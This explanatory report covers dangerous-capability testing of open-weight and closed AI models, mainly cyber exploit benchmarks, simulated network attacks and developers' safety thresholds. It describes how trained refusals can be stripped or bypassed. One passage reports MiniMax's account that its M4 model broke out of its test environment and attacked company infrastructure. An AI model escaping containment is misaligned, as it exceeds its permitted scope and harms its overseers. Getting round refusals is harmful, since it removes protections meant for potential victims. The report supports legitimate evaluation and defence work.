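# Dangerous-capability test results for open-weight and older AI models

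## Open weights, danger thresholds and the closed models that crossed them

Dangerous-capability assessments test how far an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause mass harm. They mainly cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. Evaluators began with the most advanced commercial systems, which a few American companies sell over the internet. They now also test older models and models that anyone can download. Most of the strongest downloadable models come from China. A company can enforce safeguards on a model it runs itself, but not on copies that thousands of people have downloaded, so it matters a good deal how long downloadable models take to catch up with the commercial ones.

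A large language model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. A comparatively short program uses them to turn input text into output text. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, and customers can use the model only through the developer's website or programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the most capable models on AISI's tests have always been closed. The most capable models at a given date make up the frontier. Models measurably behind them are sub-frontier, including both open-weight models and older closed ones.

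The largest open-weight models are far too big to run on a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives the file size as about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Most users will rent servers or pay a hosting company. A host could in principle monitor for abuse as a developer does, but a user who wants to avoid monitoring can run the same file elsewhere.

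### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model can respond to misuse by running classifiers, which are programs that flag or block dangerous requests. It can also ban accounts, limit risky features to customers whose identity it has checked, repair safeguards that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. These measures work because every request passes through the developer's servers. Publishing the weights removes that control, and AISI describes the loss as permanent because copies spread and people run them on private machines that no one monitors. An open-weight model from 2025 will still be available in 2035, even if it has become a liability.

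Open-weight models come with one safeguard, their trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers instil it late in training by rewarding the model for refusing such requests, and anyone who holds the weights can undo it with a little further training in the other direction. Erasing the refusal behaviour directly takes even less computing. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal in each depended largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing and kept nearly all their other abilities. Sometimes users can get past refusals without changing the model. AISI's testers did so with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model that occasionally refused, by asking again a few times.

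A licence can still place conditions on use. According to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, the licence for GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, another Beijing developer, requires hosting providers with revenue above 10 billion dollars to pass a safety review. This condition binds large companies but does nothing to stop a criminal group from using the model.

AISI lists several benefits of open weights: private hosting with no data going back to the developer, adaptation to special tasks, low cost, and a stable base that no provider can alter or switch off. Its own researchers also need access to weights for some of their safety work. Refusals by closed models can hinder defenders too. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its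 own systems after guardrails on American frontier models blocked the work.

AISI argues for measuring the gap between closed and open-weight models because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a given hacking ability, defenders with access to them can find and fix flaws before the same ability becomes available without safeguards. Evaluators express this time as a lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well on a stated test.

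### How the tests work and who runs them

An assessment starts with a way harm could happen, such as an amateur trying to grow a pathogen or a criminal trying to take over a company network. The evaluators break that path into tasks they can safely set and score. Biology tests include questions about laboratory troubleshooting and trials that compare people working with a model to people working without it. The difference between the two groups' results is called uplift. Cyber tests include capture-the-flag tasks (hacking puzzles solved by retrieving a hidden string), writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and attacks on simulated networks. Autonomy tests use long software tasks, or the separate steps a model would need to copy itself to another machine.

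The evaluators then connect the model to tools, give it a token budget (a cap on the text it may read and write, counted in word fragments) and let it try each task several times. On its standard set of cyber tasks, AISI allows five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. Getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools, budget and extra training is called elicitation, and weak elicitation produces a low score that reveals little about the model. Evaluators interpret scores by comparing them with those of human experts at known levels of experience, or of earlier models they already understand. Results in one domain don't carry over to another, and AISI warns against treating its cyber findings as evidence about anything else.

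Four kinds of organisation do this work. The first is government institutes such as AISI, whose nearest counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 within about three weeks of its release (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The two institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before the date Moonshot had announced for releasing the weights. Developers, the second kind, test their own models, and their results are often the only ones available on launch day. The third kind is non-profits such as METR, known for measuring autonomy, and SecureBio, which specialises in biology. The fourth is private security firms that developers hire, such as Irregular.

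### Thresholds, and what it means not to rule one out

A test score alone does not oblige a company to do anything, so the leading American developers have written policies that tie scores to decisions. These policies name capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that call for stronger safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones. For biology, High means that the model can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. For cyber, it means that the model removes the bottlenecks that keep attacks from scaling, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A model reaches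 the Critical level for cyber if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version in force in May 2025 set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that crossed it required AI Safety Level 3 protections against misuse by customers and theft of the weights. These protections would do little for a model whose weights are already public.

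Evaluators cannot ethically test whether a model helps an amateur build a working weapon, so they use easier tasks instead. A model that fails these would presumably fail the real task, so the developer can conclude that it is below the danger threshold. A model that passes might still fail the real task, which also depends on tacit skill, materials and luck. The developer then cannot tell whether the model has crossed the threshold, and both companies' policies provide for strengthening safeguards in that case. Most of the closed models below triggered safeguards for this reason.

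When an open-weight model scores as well as one of these closed models, it has reached the level at which the closed model's developer could no longer vouch that its model was harmless. People who think the developers were overcautious will tolerate a short lag between closed and open models, while people who think the developers set the right threshold will object that the open model is circulating without the protections its closed equal was thought to need. Measuring the lag better won't settle this disagreement, which is about where the threshold belongs.

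### The closed models that set off safeguards

A trigger model is a closed model whose test results led its developer to strengthen safeguards or restrict access. Five of them mark the main steps between May 2025 and September 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its Level 3 protections active, mainly because of biological risks. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company wrote that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold, but that after steady gains in weapons-related knowledge it could no longer rule out the danger as it had with earlier models. The protections included classifiers that monitor conversations in real time for a narrow class of weapons requests, and tighter controls on moving the weights out of the company's systems.

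OpenAI reached the same position eight weeks later. On 17 July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a virtual computer for the user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a launch), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described its choice as precautionary.

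OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. According to its system card, this was the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution and without proof that the model had reached that level.

The response to Claude Mythos Preview was more drastic. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the model's announcement to 7 April 2026 and reports that Anthropic withheld it from commercial release, instead opening it to selected partners for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. The concern was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Independent evidence of that skill comes from AISI, which counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began.

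Of the five, GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a developer declaring that a model had reached a threshold, rather than saying only that it could not rule this out. In early August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for the model. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first model at that level. It began a limited rollout two days later and restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

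The date a model is said to have crossed a danger threshold therefore reflects the company's judgement as well as the model's ability, and companies' safeguards differ accordingly. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, by August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic required organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A developer can enforce such a requirement only if the model is closed.

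### The open-weight models

A handful of open-weight models account for most of the test results.

| Model | Maker | Weights public |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (two sizes) | OpenAI, United States | 5 August 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | about April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | end of July 2026 (announced date) |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | about end of August 2026 |
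| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 5 November 2026 |

The DeepSeek date is inferred from AISI's statement that the model came five months after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has since taken that title. Moonshot put its weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). On 3 December it still ranked first among open-weight models on researcher Sebastian Raschka's fixed index of general ability, with 337 points against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2 (reported by HeadTopics in *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*). It is less clear that it leads on hacking. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, while the open-weight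 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

Moonshot had deliberately limited its model by removing cyber-related data from the training material while keeping general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes its aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" through open weights. Unlike an American capability threshold, this limit is relative to what already exists, so the level it permits rises whenever a closed model improves. The filtering also had a modest effect. A version without it solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 33.3% for the older Kimi K3, and the filtering removed about a sixth of that gain. Either general programming skill carries over to hacking, or the filter missed a good deal. No outside group has verified the figures.

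Z.ai had taken a different approach in August. It trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, announced on 14 August that the model was good enough at this to be a concern, and withheld the weights for two weeks of safety work while chosen security partners used it. According to Axios, the company admitted that it could not control how people used or altered the model after release. The partners presumably repaired some flaws in those two weeks, but that is a very short preparation time in AISI's sense of the term.

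Two stronger models may also get open weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026 and intends to publish the weights once it has finished its safety measures, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). Xataka found no release date. The Shanghai company MiniMax unveiled M4 on 3 December and hoped to release the weights within weeks, after internal and outside safety reviews. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) summarises MiniMax's own account that M4 chained together several unknown software flaws during development, broke out of its test environment and attacked the company's infrastructure. MiniMax has weakened the cyber abilities of the public version and will offer a separate Cyber edition only to security research institutions that meet its conditions.

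## Offensive cyber test suites and exploit benchmarks

In 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight models were well behind the best closed model on hacking tests. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models through 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the gap was widest in cyber and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that V3.1 scored 40% on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74%. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the evaluation compares American and Chinese models more than closed and open-weight ones.

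The 2026 results are much closer. How close depends on the test, and on which closed model the evaluators choose for comparison.

Most of these results come from suites of separate tasks, each with its own starting files, goal and automatic check for success. The model works on an isolated computer through a scaffold, a small program that runs the model's commands and returns their output. An attempt ends when the model succeeds, gives up or uses up its token budget, and the score is the share of attempts or tasks that succeed. Because failing one task doesn't block the next, a suite gives evaluators many data points and shows which skills a model lacks. It is much less informative about whether the model could carry out a long attack from start to finish, which evaluators test on simulated networks.

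### AISI's 70 tasks

AISI's suite covers finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites, and cryptography. In July 2026 the institute published results on 70 tasks, a subset of its 96 that allows comparison with older models. It sorts them by the experience a person would typically need:

| Level | Typical human background | Tasks |
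|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical training, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

With its usual five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to the older Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.3-Codex is one of the five trigger models, so on this suite an open-weight model had caught up with a closed model that had triggered safeguards.

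The match between open and closed models is least certain at the expert level, which has only eight tasks. A single task that one model always solves and another never does creates a gap of 12.5 percentage points between their expert scores. The match doesn't seem to depend on the token budget. AISI also ran the full 96-task suite with 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original allowance, and each open model still matched the same closed models.

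The open models cost less to run than closed models with equal scores. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. The figures also leave out tasks that either model sometimes failed, which are presumably the harder ones. An attacker with a fixed budget could still give the cheaper model many more tries, an advantage that a test allowing every model five attempts doesn't capture.

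AISI found that open-weight models matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier. It cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### CAISI's results for GLM-5.2

In the same month, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with those stronger models on two cyber benchmarks. One is CTF-Archive-Diamond, which measures the percentage of tasks solved in a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks that CAISI took from a training platform developed at Arizona State University.

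Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench to measure how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into an exploit. It uses 41 flaws, all from after 2023, in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen automatic checks, called flags, record its progress. The lowest flags require only reaching the faulty code or crashing the program, and the highest require arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker can run any code on the target. CAISI reports the percentage of all available flags that a model captured. Because the model is given the flaw, ExploitBench does not measure skill at finding flaws.

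| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 32% (estimated) | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | no result | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

The standard errors are about 3 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 1 point on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 is therefore clearly behind all three closed models on ExploitBench and clearly behind GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's finding on a different set of tasks.

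The two benchmarks rank the closed models differently. On the capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly above Mythos Preview, though the difference is within the noise, and 22 points above Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored well below Mythos Preview and was nearly level with Opus 4.8. Whether an open model has caught up with the frontier on cyber therefore depends on the benchmark.

CAISI tested versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with the developers' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off, leaving only the refusals trained into the models. The public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have those safeguards on. The table therefore compares what GLM-5.2 can do for anyone who downloads it with what the closed models could do without their outer safeguards. Refusals probably didn't lower GLM-5.2's scores, because it never refused in a separate check on ten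 ExploitBench tasks.

The institute ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers in a compressed format that Z.ai also appears to use for its customers. To check that it hadn't misconfigured the model, the institute reproduced Z.ai's published results on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. On the capture-the-flag tasks, each model had a budget of a million weighted tokens. Text the model writes counts in full, while text it reads counts for much less, because a model that rereads its whole working history at every step would otherwise soon run out.

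The figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation, which ran the model on only some of the tasks and estimated the overall score statistically. V4 Pro scored 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, while Opus 4.6 scored 46%. DeepSeek's own report had suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable overall as Opus 4.6. CAISI attributes the disagreement largely to the choice of tests, and notes that it committed to its own benchmarks before seeing any results. AISI also ranked V4 Pro below Opus 4.6, level with the earlier Opus 4.5.

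### Kimi K3 gets further without finishing

Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks, capturing 32% of ExploitBench flags in the joint assessment, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. However, K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. By that measure, K3 was still some way short of the abilities that had worried Anthropic in April.

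K3's score of 0 out of 41 comes from a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 5% would get the same score about one time in eight. K3's true rate could have been a few percent, but it is very unlikely to have been close to that of the leading models.

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also rose, from 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July to 24%. The standard error on CAISI's score was under one point, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. A difference in how the evaluators ran the test seems more likely. CAISI, for instance, uses AutoNudge, which prompts a stalled model to review its progress and continue. A difference of two or three points between two evaluators' ExploitBench scores shouldn't count for much.

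UK AISI and CAISI could run fewer tests than usual on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted the model before its weights were public. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after that assessment, and Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete, working attacks had worried them most, more than its skill at finding flaws. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had written in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had reached the public.

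The main evidence comes from ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%), as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

The observed difference of 1.5 percentage points is too small to show which model is better. If the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 points either way, so the results are consistent with Mythos Preview being as much as 6 points better or 3 points worse. Evaluators would need roughly 8,000 attempts per model to reliably detect a true difference of 1.5 points.

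The attempts aren't independent, though. The total of 410 matches ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, and some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, so a model that succeeds once on a flaw will probably succeed on it again. In the extreme case, where a model either always or never succeeds on a flaw, 50 successes would mean five flaws and 56 would mean about six, so a single flaw could account for the whole difference.

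Statisticians adjust for correlation between attempts on the same flaw by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per flaw and ρ is the correlation. With m = 10 and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 410 attempts then carry about as much information as 75 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to nearly 11 points. Both models were tested on the same flaws, so comparing them flaw by flaw would recover some of the lost precision. The wider margin applies only to conclusions about flaws beyond these 41, but those are the conclusions that matter to defenders, because the tested flaws are in outdated versions of V8.

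The test can't separate GLM-5.3 from Mythos Preview, but the two may not be equal. GLM-5.3 could still be 6 points worse, which would make its success rate little more than half of Mythos Preview's. The results do rule out a gap like the one between Kimi K3 and the strongest models in July.

Clustering also affects what a 12% success rate would mean to an attacker. If attempts were independent, ten tries at any flaw would succeed at least once about 73% of the time. In practice, the attacker would probably succeed repeatedly on a few flaws and never on many others. The number of different flaws a model can exploit is therefore more informative than the number of successful attempts.

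Anthropic also used an internal test of binary exploitation (attacks on compiled programs), in which success means a "full control-flow hijack", where the attacker controls which instructions the program runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026) reports success rates of 4% for GLM-5.3, 6% for Mythos Preview, and 0% for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Kumari adds that the 100 tasks were chosen at random and that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none of them.

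Assuming one attempt per task, that is four successes against six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even four against zero could be chance, since two equally good models with four successes between them would have all four go to the same model about 12% of the time. Pooling the four older or weaker models gives better evidence, because four successes in 100 attempts against none in 400 is very unlikely to be luck. GLM-5.3 had almost certainly gained an ability that earlier open-weight models lacked, but it is much harder to tell from so few successes how much of Mythos Preview's ability it has.

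Some of GLM-5.3's success elsewhere may have come from memory. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the security firm Irregular found that the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code despite instructions not to. Anthropic also had human researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for previously unknown flaws, where recalling a published answer would help less.

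### Complete exploits and partial milestones

For ExploitBench, Anthropic counted complete exploits, while CAISI reports the share of flags captured, which includes partial progress. The same models can rank differently on the two measures.

Suppose Model A captures 10 of the 16 flags on each of the 41 flaws but never achieves code execution. It scores 62.5% on flags and has no complete exploits. Model B captures all 16 flags on 20 flaws and none on the other 21, so it scores 49% but has 20 complete exploits. Model B is far more useful to an attacker, even though it ranks lower on partial progress.

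The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview depends heavily on whether it is measured by flags captured or by arbitrary code execution. GPT-5.5 captured about 70% as many flags as Mythos Preview in CAISI's tests. But the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* reports that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one.

| Model | Share of flags captured | Complete exploits |
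|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% (CAISI); 24% (UK AISI and CAISI) | no figure |
| Kimi K3 | 32% (UK AISI and CAISI) | 0 of 41 flaws (UK AISI and CAISI) |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% (CAISI) | 1 of 41 flaws (Center for AI Safety) |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% (Z.ai's own figure) | 50 of 410 attempts (Anthropic) |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% (CAISI) | 18 of 41 flaws (Center for AI Safety); 56 of 410 attempts (Anthropic) |

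The last step seems much harder than the earlier ones. GPT-5.5's flag score is 9 points higher than Kimi K3's, and it exploited one flaw where Kimi K3 exploited none. Mythos Preview's flag score is 16 points higher than GPT-5.5's, and it exploited 18 flaws. The figures come from different test runs, so they may not be exactly comparable, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

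CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, found that the model could fully automate exploits at a level similar to Mythos Preview, according to Tom's Hardware. CAISI also estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by around four months, The Straits Times reported. Both findings can be true because Mythos Preview was already four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and the leading systems had improved since. A lag estimate can also cover a wider range of skills than exploit-building, as CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 did by including capture-the-flag results. A model unusually strong at exploits could therefore match Mythos Preview on complete exploits while ranking lower overall.

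The number of complete exploits is the better measure of whether an open-weight model has reached the level that led Anthropic to restrict access, because Anthropic was worried about finished attacks. The flag score is more useful as an early warning. It showed progress from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 while K3 still had no complete exploits. It also draws on hundreds of checks per model, so a few lucky successes affect it less.

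### Z.ai's own figures

Z.ai published its own cyber results when it announced GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) compares them with the scores of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

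The company's headline claim was that GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 83.6%, on CyberGym. These differences are too small to mean much. In CyberGym's main task, the model receives a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it, which is narrower than finding known vulnerabilities, as Axios described the test. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) makes a similar objection and cites a result in the CyberGym paper that shows how few crashes were real discoveries. Manual checking reduced 759 crashes to nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws, or about one in 84.

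By Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 was level with the best American systems at triggering known flaws but well behind at turning flaws into attacks. It captured about 70% as many ExploitBench flags as Mythos 5 and completed about half as many tasks on ExploitGym, another exploit-building benchmark.

Z.ai's ExploitBench result for GLM-5.3 looks less impressive than Anthropic's result for the same model, even though Z.ai had an obvious incentive to make its model look good. Much of the difference comes from the comparison model. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and found them close. Z.ai's score of 54.4% is also close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though scores from different testers may not be directly comparable. The same 54.4% looks clearly lower when compared with Mythos 5.

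The jump from GLM-5.2 is larger than either of those gaps. Z.ai built both models on the same 700-billion-parameter base and attributes the whole improvement to further training, including cyber practice in controlled environments. If its figure is right, that training more than doubled the ExploitBench score in the two months between announcements. AISI and CAISI's July measurements were accurate for GLM-5.2 but a poor guide to what the same base model could do by the end of August.

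## Attacks on simulated company networks

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program on one machine. To steal a company's data, the attacker still has to find passwords on that machine, use them to reach other machines, and repeat this until they reach the one that holds the data. Evaluators test this with a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out the whole attack. The model has to choose its own route, keep track of what it has learned and recover from failures. A failure at one step can keep it from reaching the next, unlike in a suite of separate tasks.

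Small differences in reliability matter more when an attack has many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same chance of succeeding at each. A model that succeeds at 93% of steps will finish about 10% of its attacks, compared with about 27% for a model that succeeds at 96% of steps and about 72% for one that succeeds at 99%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step and real steps differ in difficulty. Still, two models with nearly equal scores on single tasks could perform very differently on a simulated network.

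### The Last Ones

AISI uses a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test how an attacker gets in. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit per attempt on AISI's separate tasks.

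The steps are checkpoints in a mostly fixed order. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* lists reconnaissance and an attack on a website first, then stolen credentials, movement between machines and reverse engineering. Near the end, the model has to compromise the system that builds the company's software and then copy data out. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

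In AISI's July 2026 results, the open-weight models did worse on this range than on separate tasks. GLM-5.2 had matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the tasks, but on the range it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.5 on the tasks, but on the range it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without a specialised toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 could make no meaningful progress on five of nine ranges that Anthropic tried.

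GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats their results as weaker evidence than the task results, though its other ranges gave broadly similar results.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. Three months later, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model known to finish it, in 1 of 10 runs. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Excluding the run it finished, K3 averaged about 15 steps.

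Ten runs are too few to establish a clear difference between three completions and one. The table gives the range of true completion rates statistically consistent with each result, assuming independent runs.

| Model | Runs finished | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Best American model by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

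If K3 and Mythos Preview were equally good and had four completions between them, the split would be 3 to 1 or more lopsided about 58% of the time. The results therefore don't show that Mythos Preview was better at finishing. They don't show that K3 had caught up either, since K3's true completion rate could be 2% and Mythos Preview's 50%. Evaluators would need about 60 runs per model to reliably detect a difference between completion rates of 10% and 30%. Token costs wouldn't prevent this for cheap models. AISI puts the cost of a full run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so 60 runs of GLM-5.2 would cost under $3,000.

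K3's gap to the best American model is much harder to explain by chance. Two equally good models would produce a split as uneven as 7 to 1 only about 2% of the time. The average steps support the same conclusion, and they include every run, not only the finished ones.

For an attacker, K3's success rate may matter less than its ability to finish an attack at all. If its true rate is 10%, 22 independent runs would give a 90% chance of at least one complete attack. On a real network, though, failed attempts could alert the defenders, who might close the route before the next one. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts, and an attack route that its designers built in. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limited their conclusion to attacks on small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by a model that already has network access and instructions to proceed.

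### Irregular's attack scenarios

The security firm Irregular tries to include some of that resistance in its test. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the firm studies a real incident, maps the attackers' options and what each one requires, and builds a new environment around that map. The environments contain monitoring tools that respond to an attacker's actions. Some also contain simulated employees the model can try to deceive, or a recorded meeting from which it has to extract a password. The firm keeps the scenarios private so that models can't have seen them in training.

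Tests of single tasks seem to overstate a model's ability to carry out a full attack when they hide its failure to connect its skills. Irregular argues instead that hiding this failure makes such tests underestimate the danger. GLM-5.2 is a good example of the overstatement. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model showed technical skill comparable to that of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on bounded tasks but completed none of the scenarios. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to finish the attack. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2's main weakness was sustained execution, which is one of the two explanations AISI had left open for the stall at step 11.

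Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular found the model better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of an attack and recovering from failed approaches. No model with a published result had completed any scenario by the end of 2025, and closed models first did so in early 2026.

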